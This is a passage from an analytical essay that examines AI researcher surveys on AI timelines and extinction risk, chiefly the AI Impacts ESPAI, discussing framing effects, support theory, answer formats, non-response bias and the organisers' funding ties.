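The objection does not apply to the direct versions, which don't mention HLMI. Without that assumption, the median stayed at 5% or rose to 10%, depending on the version, and the means were higher. The estimates should have fallen if the assumption had been inflating them. Dietterich could reply that respondents reached the direct versions last, after the value question had asked them to imagine HLMI, and may have carried the assumption over. The survey can't rule that out, because nobody received the questions in the opposite order.

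Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were carrying out a careful risk analysis, and he wanted funding for research that would assess each risk and benefit properly. Grace answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that there should be at least one survey to find out. In the FAQ she says that the right response to the forecasts is often urgent, more dedicated analysis of the problems rather than action on the exact numbers, which is close to what Dietterich wanted. They differ over whether rough estimates are worth publishing before that analysis exists.

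### The missing mechanism

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. He also found the scenarios unclear about what the AI could do and when.

He is right about the general extinction question, which tells respondents only that the cause is "future AI advances". One person may picture terrorists using a chatbot to design a virus in 2030, and another may picture a civilisation of machines crowding people out in 2300. The loss-of-control question narrows this to one broad kind of cause, but it doesn't specify how losing control would lead to catastrophe either. The value question does at least define what the machines can do, though Dietterich's complaint then applies again.

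Leaving out the mechanism let AI Impacts ask about the total risk, which is what people want to know, rather than one part of it. An insurer can estimate how likely a house is to burn down without specifying how the fire would start, because it has records of thousands of fires. Researchers estimating the risk of extinction have no such records, so an account of how it would happen is one of the few things they could use to check their numbers. Without that account, readers can't tell whether an answer of 5% was carefully considered or a guess.

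The omission of a cause also makes the answers hard to act on. Stricter controls on laboratories that make DNA to order would help against engineered viruses but not against an AI system that ignores its operators. A follow-up item could have asked respondents for the most likely cause. Kauk added one when he put the general extinction question to language models. He offered four causes, and 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI. The item took little extra space, though its results don't show what researchers would have chosen.

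Van Erven also worried that vague talk of extinction works as a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems. Grace replied that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". The questionnaire did cover the urgent problems, and half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. According to Portfolio, 83% of the 2024 respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said so of the manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% and 43% for the two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. Van Erven has a better case against the news coverage, since the extinction figure made the headlines in January 2024 and deepfakes mostly did not.

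### What respondents wanted done

Someone who sees a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction might want AI research to slow down. AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". It told them to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. This removed a common reason for not slowing down, the fear that a less careful rival would take the lead.

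| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than now | 34.7% | 34% |
| of which "much slower" | 4.8% | 9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Faster than now | 38.4% | 34% |

Portfolio's figures for 2024 add up to 97%, and it does not explain the missing 3%. About the same share of respondents preferred a slower pace in both years, but the share who wanted a much slower pace nearly doubled. Support for faster progress fell slightly. None of the three options had a majority in either year.

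In 2023, at least about 23% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance or more but still preferred AI progress to continue at its current speed or faster. That figure assumes that all of the 34.7% who preferred a slower pace were among the 57.8% who gave at least 5%. The true share is probably higher, because some of those who wanted a slower pace will have had other concerns, such as jobs or misinformation.

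AI Impacts did not ask for reasons, but the combination is easy to defend. A researcher may believe that a five-year delay would not change the risk, because the hard problems can only be discovered once more capable systems exist. She may expect AI to cure diseases, and object that people would die of them during the delay. Or she may be thinking of a catastrophe in the distant future and see no link between it and the pace of AI development over the next five years. A supporter of slowing down would answer that the methods for controlling AI systems need time to catch up with what the systems can do, even if nobody can yet say what those methods will be.

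More safety research had far broader support. The share who wanted society to give it higher priority was 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024, according to Portfolio. In 2023, some respondents read the definition of safety research from earlier surveys, whose examples included research on long-term existential risks. Others read a version with one more example, methods for finding and reducing bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' answers and combined the groups. The result suggests that support did not depend on whether people thought of safety research as work on distant catastrophes or on present-day harms.

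By the same arithmetic, at least 35% of respondents in 2023 wanted more safety research but did not prefer a slower pace. More safety research is easier to agree to, because respondents could ask for it without saying what society should give up to fund it, while a slower pace means waiting longer for whatever good they expect AI to do.

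## How wording and answer format change the estimates

AI Impacts randomly assigns question wordings to ESPAI respondents, so if two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible. When two versions ask for the same thing, any such difference is a framing effect, a change caused by a question's phrasing rather than its content. Some rewordings move a forecast by decades, while others, such as adding an example to the definition of safety research, have no visible effect.

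### Supplying the years or supplying the odds

Half the respondents to a date question are given probabilities and supply the years, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities format. The other half are given years and supply the probabilities, which it calls the fixed-years format. Each respondent gets the same format for the whole survey. The fixed years are 10, 20 and 50 for most milestones but 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI, because of a mistake in an earlier survey that AI Impacts has kept for consistency.

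Someone with settled beliefs should give consistent answers in both formats. If she thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of existing within 20 years, she should answer "20 years" when asked how long it will take to reach a 50% chance, and "50%" when asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years. In 2023 the two halves of the sample gave very different answers. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (2040) in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years (2057) in the fixed-years group. The fixed-years format had also produced later dates in the earlier waves. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, and their published date of 2047 falls between the two groups' forecasts.

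A dislike of bold probabilities might explain the gap. A cautious respondent asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years may say 30%, because anything higher sounds rash. If she is instead asked when the probability will reach 50%, she may say "about 20 years", because that sounds moderate. Some respondents also had trouble with the task. In 2023, 196 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the deadline moved further away, which is inconsistent because more time can't make a milestone less likely to have been reached. The survey team removed those answers.

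The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13-year drop in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023. Still, the direction in which researchers' expectations are moving is much more reliable than any particular date. AI Impacts used both formats in both years, so a bias that affects both years equally disappears when one forecast is subtracted from the other. Even the slower format's 2023 forecast of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

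### Every task or every occupation

The difference between HLMI (every task) and FAOL (every occupation) is larger still.

| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 dates come from Portfolio. The gap has nearly halved in two years, mainly because both dates have moved closer to the present. In each wave, FAOL was roughly four times as far away as HLMI (93 years against 24 in 2023, and 74 against 18 in 2024), so respondents still seem to find the two questions just as different. The gap is much smaller for the earliest plausible dates. In the 2023 forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and FAOL by 2037.

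The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the gap the weirdest part of the survey. He asked whether researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people, including AI research, to exist for generations without much changing. Probably few of them do. Different people answered the two questions, so hardly anyone could have noticed the conflict.

Grace and colleagues call the gap a framing effect in so far as HLMI and FAOL refer to the same event, and they list several ways in which respondents may have taken them for different events:

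- Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who expect a war or a collapse could therefore give a later date for FAOL.
- Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may take FAOL to require that employers actually adopt the machines, although the question tells them to consider only feasibility.
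- The FAOL question comes after questions about particular jobs, and thinking through examples may change what people expect.

The disruption explanation can't carry much of the gap unless researchers think a severe interruption of science is likely. The adoption explanation is easier to believe, because careful readers make the same mistake. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, describe FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". That is the reading the survey tells respondents to avoid. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, and human researchers checked it.)

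The order of the questions may also help explain why FAOL estimates are later than HLMI estimates. Just before the FAOL question, respondents have to name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automatable. FAOL can't arrive before that occupation can be automated, so respondents answer with a hard case in mind. The HLMI question covers "every task" but doesn't prompt them to think of the hardest one. The largest group of write-in answers (91) were computer and mathematical occupations, the category closest to the respondents' own work. AI Impacts could test this explanation by leaving out the occupation questions for half of the FAOL group.

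Until someone resolves the disagreement between the task and occupation answers, a single year is a poor summary. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the two sets of answers and quoting two points on the combined curve: a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This shows more of the uncertainty, but it presents a disagreement between two questions as doubt about one event. The range hides the fact that people asked about tasks mostly gave early dates, while people asked about occupations mostly gave late ones.

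### When a part seems likelier than the whole

Wording affects the answers to the extinction questions. In both 2022 and 2023, the median estimate was 5% for extinction caused by AI in general but 10% for extinction caused by loss of control over AI. These estimates are inconsistent because the general question includes loss of control, so its probability should be at least as high.

The contradiction is between groups, not within any one person's answers. If everyone were coherent, each person's answer to the general question would be at least as high as their answer on loss of control, and the same would be true of the averages. Random assignment makes each group's average a fair estimate for all respondents. In 2023, however, the average was 16.2% for the general question and 19.4% for loss of control. With groups of that size, a gap of 3.2 points would arise by chance in fewer than one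 in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap of 4.8 points was in the same direction but could be chance, since only 311 people answered the two versions. At least some researchers must therefore give a higher probability when asked the narrower question.

Psychologists have known this pattern for decades. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake than other people gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, offers an account of such results. It holds that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support *s*, which is the strength of the evidence and examples that it brings to mind, and the judged probability of *A* is

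*P*(*A*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(not *A*)]

The important assumption is that a broad description, *A*, has no more support than its parts, *A*₁ and *A*₂, have together when listed separately: *s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂). People who read "future AI advances" don't think of every possible disaster, so they overlook some of the support.

Suppose one researcher assigns a support of 10 to losing control of AI, 2 to all other AI catastrophes together, and 90 to no catastrophe. On the loss-of-control question she answers 10/100, or 10%. The general question is vaguer and brings less to mind, so its support might be only 5, and she answers 5/95, or about 5%. If the general question listed both kinds of catastrophe, she would answer 12/102, or about 12%. Support theory allows a part to be judged more likely than the whole in this way but doesn't require it, so the survey result is compatible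 with the theory but doesn't confirm it. A better test would be a fourth version of the question that listed several causes. If the theory is right, that version should draw higher answers than either the general or the loss-of-control question.

Another explanation is grammatical. The loss-of-control question asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction", and a hasty reader may assume that the inability is a given. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance of losing control, and a 40% chance of extinction if that happens, should answer 10%, but will answer 40% if they assume that control is already lost.

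The median of 5% on the general question is less reliable than it looks. AI Impacts infers an overall risk of at least 5% from the answers to the 100-year question. By the same reasoning, the 10% figure for loss of control implies an overall risk of at least 10%, but the people asked about overall risk gave a median of 5%. Raising the general figure or lowering the loss-of-control figure would make the two consistent, and the answers don't show which change researchers would make if they saw both questions together.

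Support theory may also help explain why the mean on the value question was only 9%. That question lists four other outcomes alongside the worst one, and spelling out the alternatives makes them seem more likely, which leaves a smaller share for disaster. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* proposed another explanation for the difference between the two questions, which is that some respondents may think severe human disempowerment would be good. They could then give it a high probability on the direct question and put nothing under "extremely bad". A few AI researchers do hold views like that, but probably too few to explain a difference of seven points.

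### Adding a time limit

The 100-year question should draw lower answers than the general question, and the mean was slightly lower, at 14.4% instead of 16.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The median was 5% for both. Taken literally, the means put almost nine tenths of the risk within the next century.

Respondents may well believe that most of the risk falls within the next hundred years. Those who expect high-level machine intelligence around 2047 have reason to think that the dangerous period will be over by then, whether or not humanity survives it. The LessWrong commenter also found it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away. But this view is hard to reconcile with the forecast for full automation of labor, which reached even odds only in 2116, seven years before the time limit. Anyone who connects the danger with full automation should therefore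 place much of it beyond the limit.

Alternatively, respondents may have paid little attention to the time limit. People often give similar answers to questions about very different quantities when each question is asked on its own, because they are expressing how worrying something seems rather than working out a rate. Asking the question with limits of ten years and a thousand years would help to distinguish the two explanations. The ten-year answers should be much lower if researchers are reasoning about time, but would stay at about 5% if they are expressing a general level of worry.

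### Percentages and odds

The largest framing effect recorded in this area comes from outside the ESPAI. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its forecasting tournament, also describes a survey of college-educated members of the public. Some gave their estimates of existential risk as percentages. Others first read examples of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X".

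According to Grace and colleagues, estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between answer formats. In one comparison, the median was 5% in the percentage format and 1 in 15 million in the other, a 750,000-fold difference. An answer of 5% makes the catastrophe 15,000 times as likely as the death by lightning in the example, while an answer of 1 in 15 million makes it one-fiftieth as likely.

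ESPAI respondents answer in percentages and see no such examples. If the format affected them as strongly as it affected the graduates, their median of 5% would mean almost nothing. Grace and colleagues concede that researchers might be affected to some degree, but they expect expertise and mathematical training to limit the effect. They also point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave, if anything, higher estimates. Grace argues in the FAQ that people who think about a subject for long enough will come across other improbable events to compare it with. If such comparisons sharply lowered estimates, the people who had thought most should give the lowest ones.

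This is decent evidence against one version of the worry, that 5% is a beginner's mistake by people who mean "practically zero", because such mistakes should become rarer with thought. It is weaker evidence that the estimates would stay about the same in a different answer format. Researchers were not randomly assigned to think about AI risk, and those who already found the danger plausible had more reason to read about it, so their high estimates may have caused their interest. Their reading was presumably about AI, and may not have included many odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, which is the kind of number one would expect from people who want to say "unlikely, but not impossible" and have no more exact figure in mind.

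AI Impacts also argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. It adds that if 5% stood for something tiny, it is unclear what the many answers of 10% or 50% stood for. These are good points, but they would apply equally to the college graduates, who could also have typed 0 or 1 and whose median was still 5% until the format changed.

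Grace makes a stronger point when she says that, to her knowledge, the effect has been seen only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be better. A list of very rare events suggests that the right answer is very small, just as a scale from 0 to 100 suggests that it is a whole-number percentage. The experiment also changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show which of them lowered the answers. The obvious next step is to repeat it with AI researchers. A hundred in each group would be enough to clearly detect an effect of roughly that size.

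### A Harvard audience and 241 language models

Two studies in 2026 put the general extinction question to very different respondents. Both got higher medians than the 5% found in 2023, but they are not necessarily independent support for a higher estimate.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. Their median answer rose from the 40 to 60% range to the 60 to 80% range.

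Kestin and Soares worded the question slightly differently from the ESPAI, telling people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This makes the question conditional and removes regulation, one of the main reasons for giving a low answer. They also replaced the blank space for a number with seven ranges. The lowest was "under 5%", and five of the seven began at 20% or higher. In the 2024 ESPAI, about three quarters of researchers answered below 25%, so most of the Harvard scale covered answers that few researchers give. People who are unsure often take the middle of a scale as a sign of what is normal, and the middle option here was 40 to 60%.

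Even with identical wording, a survey of people who attended a talk with that title represents only its audience. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and also that listeners may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey is more useful as a measure of how easily people's answers change. After about an hour, 29 people had moved to a higher range and 6 to a lower one. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, 9 moved up and none moved down, while of the 10 self-described experts, none moved up and 2 moved down. Before the talk, people who knew more about the arguments did not give significantly different estimates from people who knew less, so this audience did not show the pattern that Grace and colleagues found among researchers.

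Kauk's survey of 241 language models used the exact wording of the general question, and the median answer was 10%. But the same message also listed four possible causes, with examples. If models respond to wording as people do, support theory suggests that such a list would raise the estimate. He used only one prompt, in English, so there is no second version to compare it with.

The greater problem is that the models' answers probably echo published surveys, as Kauk acknowledges, and so can't confirm them. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. The 241 models were also trained on much the same text, so their answers aren't independent. However, Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. Simple copying would not obviously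 produce this pattern. He suggests testing whether such estimates persist in models whose training data leave out the published figures.

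## Who answered and who did not

Although AI Impacts can randomly assign question wordings, it can't control who replies. About 15% of the researchers it reached in 2023 took the survey, and the other 85% may hold different views.

### How AI Impacts recruited respondents

For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues collected the names of everyone who had published at one of the six venues in 2022. They found email addresses for 92% of them by searching those publications and other sources. The 2022 wave was smaller by design, since it went to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021.

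| Stage | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected | About 21,800 | – |
| Email addresses | 20,066 | 19,874 |
| Working addresses | 18,459 | – |
| Responses | 2,778 | 2,052 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |

In 2023 the team ran a pilot on a tenth of the addresses. It offered half of the pilot group $50, or a donation of the same value, and offered the other half nothing. The half offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the half it had offered nothing. It sent the remaining invitations on 15 October, followed by four reminders, and closed the survey on 24 October.

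The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the $50 payment works out to nearly $190 an hour. Paying that much is meant to give people with no interest in the future of AI a reason to answer. It won't tempt everyone equally, because a doctoral student has more use for $50 than an engineer at a large technology company, and in some countries respondents could only give the money to charity.

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But it named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys in the series, so a recipient who looked these up could have worked out that the survey would cover risk.

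The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, which does not explain how AI Impacts came to invite the wrong people. People invited by mistake gave 472 of the 2,052 responses (23%). The 10% response rate includes them, which makes it hard to interpret. If no one else was invited by mistake, the rate among the intended recipients was 8.1% (1,580 of 19,402). If others were invited by mistake and did not respond, the rate was higher.

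### What the missing 85% could hide

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from people who don't. A low response rate makes a large bias possible but doesn't cause one. If the 15% who answered held the same mix of views as those who didn't, their answers would be as good as a full count, apart from sampling error.

In 2023, 51% of those who answered the loss-of-control question put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. Since 15% of the researchers answered, these respondents make up 0.15 × 51% = 7.65% of the whole population. The true share could be anywhere from about 8%, if none of the remaining 85% would give an estimate that high, to about 93%, if all of them would. At the 2024 response rate of 10%, the same calculation gives a range from 5% to 95%.

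Neither extreme is believable. It is more useful to ask how strongly worry would have to affect people's willingness to answer. Let *s* be the share of worried people among respondents, *p* the share in the whole population, and *r* the number of times likelier a worried person is to answer than anyone else. Then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *r* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

For a true share of 25%, *r* would have to be (0.51/0.49) / (0.25/0.75), or about 3.1.

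| True share of worried researchers | Response rate among the worried | Response rate among the rest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 12% | 21% | 0.6 |
| 51% | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| 40% | 19% | 12% | 1.6 |
| 25% | 31% | 10% | 3.1 |
| 10% | 77% | 8% | 9.4 |

A commenter in the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* similarly estimated that a reported share of 40% would shrink to about 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer. The commenter thought a threefold difference was implausibly large, and that even a revision of that size would be comparable to the survey's other errors.

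That seems right for an invitation that doesn't mention risk. Self-selection can be far stronger when people know the subject in advance. Before the Harvard book talk on AI and extinction, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap partly to who chose to come.

Much less than a threefold difference in response rates could change the well-known median of 5%. On the value question, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The true median would be below 5% if fewer than half of everyone invited held that view. That would be the case if people who held it were about 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest (roughly 17% against 13%).

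The rise between 2023 and 2024 could also come from a change in who answered. Across the three direct versions of the extinction question, the share of worried respondents went from about 47% to 51%. The same rise would appear without any change in opinion if worried researchers were as likely as others to respond in 2023 and 1.2 times as likely in 2024. The response rate fell by at least a quarter between the two surveys, so the mix of respondents may well have changed.

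### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

To look for bias, Grace and colleagues randomly sampled 369 people who had responded in 2023 and 589 who had not. They used public information to try to establish each person's gender, region, citation count and PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

| Group | Likelihood of responding, relative to the average | Approximate response rate |
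|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% | 9% |
| Women | 66% | 10% |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% | 13% |

According to the abstract of the journal version, "most groups responded at similar rates", which makes these figures sound more alike than they are. The figures are also rough. Only about one person in ten in each sample was a woman, so the figure for women is based on a few dozen people in each.

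A group's low response rate distorts the results only if its members also have different opinions from other researchers. Researchers in industry and academia both had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, so the shortage of industry researchers probably had little effect on that figure. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But if women make up 10% of the population and about 7% of respondents, correcting the balance would lower the overall mean by only a third of a percentage point, even if women's average estimate were ten points lower than men's.

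Answers differed more by region. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Grace and colleagues also found that Asian graduates expected HLMI sooner than North American graduates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Asian graduates were less likely to respond, so AI Impacts argues that an unbiased survey would make AI look both nearer and more dangerous.

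On the value question, the Asian group's median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as everyone else's. Their median for an extremely good outcome was 15%, compared with 10% in North America, and they gave less probability to outcomes that were bad on balance. Adding more of them to the sample would raise the direct extinction estimates but make the answers to the value question more hopeful.

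The main limit of the comparison is that public records don't contain opinions. Two male professors in Germany with similar careers would match on every characteristic the team checked, even if one took the survey out of curiosity and the other deleted the email because he thinks talk of superhuman machines is nonsense.

The team also compared people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the full 2023 sample, and found very similar opinions. This is good evidence that adding four venues did not distort the comparison with 2022. But this check can't detect non-response bias, because it included only people who had answered. If sceptics at all six venues had ignored the invitation equally often, respondents from each venue would still have given similar answers.

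### People who opened the survey and left

Few of the researchers who started the survey gave up when they reached the questions about extinction. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question got to the last page. She also works out a worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped the final extinction question were the least concerned of all. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

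About 490 other people, or about 15% of everyone who looked at the questions, left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all 490 had been unworried, the 51% on the loss-of-control question would fall to 43%. Many must have left for unrelated reasons, such as a lack of time.

Respondents could skip every question except the value question. A researcher who rejected the idea of HLMI still had to enter five percentages or abandon the survey.

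Grace also argues that, since so few people left the survey when they reached the questions about extinction, few can have stayed away because they expected such questions. This is weaker than her other arguments. The direct extinction question comes at the end, when respondents are a minute or two away from $50, so they have more reason to continue than someone who can delete the invitation in a second.

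### Eager safety researchers and absent sceptics

Grace accepts that people who work on reducing existential risk from AI are probably more likely than others to take part. Many know and like the survey, and a handful have written to check that their colleagues had been invited. But she thinks there are too few of them to matter. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which is the answer such people would be expected to give.

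A rough calculation supports her. If all of that 10.3% were worried and were removed from the sample, the share of worried respondents on the loss-of-control question would drop from 51% to 46%. On the value question, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance would drop from 58% to 53%, so the median would not change.

The opposite problem is harder to measure because the people involved didn't answer. Thomas Dietterich declined the 2023 survey after reading its questions, and he can't be the only one. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they didn't want to take part. Out of tens of thousands of people, 12 did. Two of them mentioned consequences they expected from such research. One didn't want to help campaigns to slow AI down, and the other thought that long-term risks were drawing attention away from systemic problems.

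Grace takes this to suggest that perhaps 10% of non-respondents declined to take part because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure is that high. If it were, and if none of those people gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, the share of researchers who do would again fall from 58% to about 53%. If both worst cases held at once, that share would be 48%, and the median answer would fall just below 5%. The 12 answers are too few to establish how many non-respondents declined because of their opinions. They did not come from a random sample, and even if they had, two out of 12 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between 2% and 48%. Grace also concedes that "no time" is an ambiguous reason, since a more concerned person might have found the time.

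Her best evidence is that the median was still 5% among those who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject, meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. People who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to take a survey because they are passionate about it, so committed campaigners can't be the source of the 5%. The result is weaker evidence on whether sceptics are missing, because a researcher can dismiss the subject after very little thought and ignore the survey for that reason.

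Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%. The much bigger gap in one of the preprint's tables can't be right. In that table, 71% of the people who had thought more, and 34% of those who had thought less, gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance on the value question. But another table in the same appendix puts the first group's median on that question at 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The two percentages would also account for about 1,000 people, nearly everyone in the sample who gave 10% or more, leaving almost nobody from the roughly 970 respondents who had thought about the subject a moderate amount. The medians of 9% and 5% on the direct questions don't depend on this table, but they support only a modest link between how much people had thought about the subject and how worried they were.

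### The 162 answers of 2022

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI comes from the 2022 survey. Critics pointed out that it rested on the 162 people who answered the loss-of-control question. Most respondents were never shown that version of the question, but some people took the small number to mean that most had refused to answer.

Grace replies in the FAQ that nearly everyone answered some version of the extinction questions. Her figures are for 2023, so they don't fully answer the complaint. In 2022, only 311 of the 738 respondents answered either of the two direct versions, although 559 answered the value question.

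A sample of 162 is small, with a 95% margin of error of eight percentage points either way for a share of about one half. The true figure for the kind of people who took the survey was therefore probably between 42% and 58%. The 2023 survey repeated the question with four times as many people and found much the same result, with a margin of four points, so the small size of the earlier sample is no longer a strong objection.

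A larger sample does not reduce non-response bias, however. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its election poll and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won 46 of the 48 states. If sceptical researchers avoid the survey, inviting researchers from six venues instead of two makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

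The response rate of the AI Impacts survey was at least as high as one could expect. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate was about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A 2009 survey of life scientists had a response rate of 15.7%, and a similarly large survey of AI researchers in 2025 had 4%. An ordinary response rate doesn't rule out bias, though, since other surveys with low response rates may be biased too.

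### The organisers' ties to effective altruism

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close links to effective altruism, paid for the 2023 survey. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Critics suspect these ties biased the results.

The logos on a survey invitation could bias the results by affecting who answers. In 2022 Grace sent out invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. With each combination, 8 to 9% of people responded before any reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. Similar response rates also don't rule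 out bias, because a logo could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics. To check for this, AI Impacts would have to compare the answers from people who saw different logos.

Two other points count against the suspicion. In 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts, the response rate was somewhat higher and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was already 5%. Grace also expects the organisers to be better known among people who studied in the United States than among those who studied in Asia, but those who studied in Asia gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction.

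On funding, Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of it goes to respondents, and she thinks it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to put the bias back. This is a fair answer to a charge of dishonesty, but not to the milder charge that funders and organisers who already share a concern will choose to ask about it. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the questionnaire and the anonymised answers, which makes the results hard to manipulate but doesn't limit which questions the team asks. Labour economists, for example, might have written three versions of a question about unemployment. The organisers' interests probably explain why the survey asks about extinction so often, but not why about half the respondents, who were free to type 0%, typed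 10% or more.

### Researchers outside the sample

Even if everyone had responded, the results would cover only people who had published at six venues in a single year. Every author counts equally, whether they led a laboratory or contributed one experiment as a student. The respondents were fairly junior. In 2023, they had a median of five years' experience in the area of AI where they had worked longest. This may matter less than it seems, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome.

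The most important missing researchers work at the frontier companies, which build the most capable systems. According to Portfolio, the survey team believes that the 2024 sample probably under-represents them, because these companies have been publishing less and less at the six venues. Industry researchers were also less likely to respond in 2023, and the two effects multiply. If a company employs 1,000 researchers, lets 100 of them publish, and 9% of those respond, the survey includes nine of its researchers. If a group of universities also employs 1,000 researchers, but 600 publish and 15% of those respond, the survey includes 90.

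We can't infer what the missing people think from the median of 5% among industry respondents, because "industry" includes anyone from a frontier developer to a bank's fraud-detection team. Frontier staff work with systems that outsiders haven't seen, so they may be better placed to judge how soon new capabilities will arrive. Their view of the danger could differ in either direction. People who think the technology will probably end in disaster have a reason not to build it, and employees who own shares have a financial reason to be optimistic. But some join these companies because they are worried and want to make the systems safer. Public statements are a poor substitute for a survey, because the people who make them are also self-selected. This applies to the run of warnings in 2026 that Portfolio describes from current and former employees of the leading laboratories.

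## Other surveys of AI researchers and what they asked instead

The ESPAI is the largest source of extinction estimates from AI researchers, but other teams have asked similar people different questions. Some asked for probabilities, some asked whether researchers agreed with a statement, one asked what worried them most, and one interviewed 25 researchers for up to an hour each. The best-known percentages from these studies range from 2% to 80%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions.

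### The value question in 2019

Between the first two ESPAI waves, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues put the value question to much the same population for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). In September 2019 they wrote to all 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 20% replied. They also wrote to the 352 people who had taken the 2016 survey, and 84 replied. Across the two groups, 373 people divided 100% among the five outcomes. Two members of the team, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had also worked on the 2016 survey.

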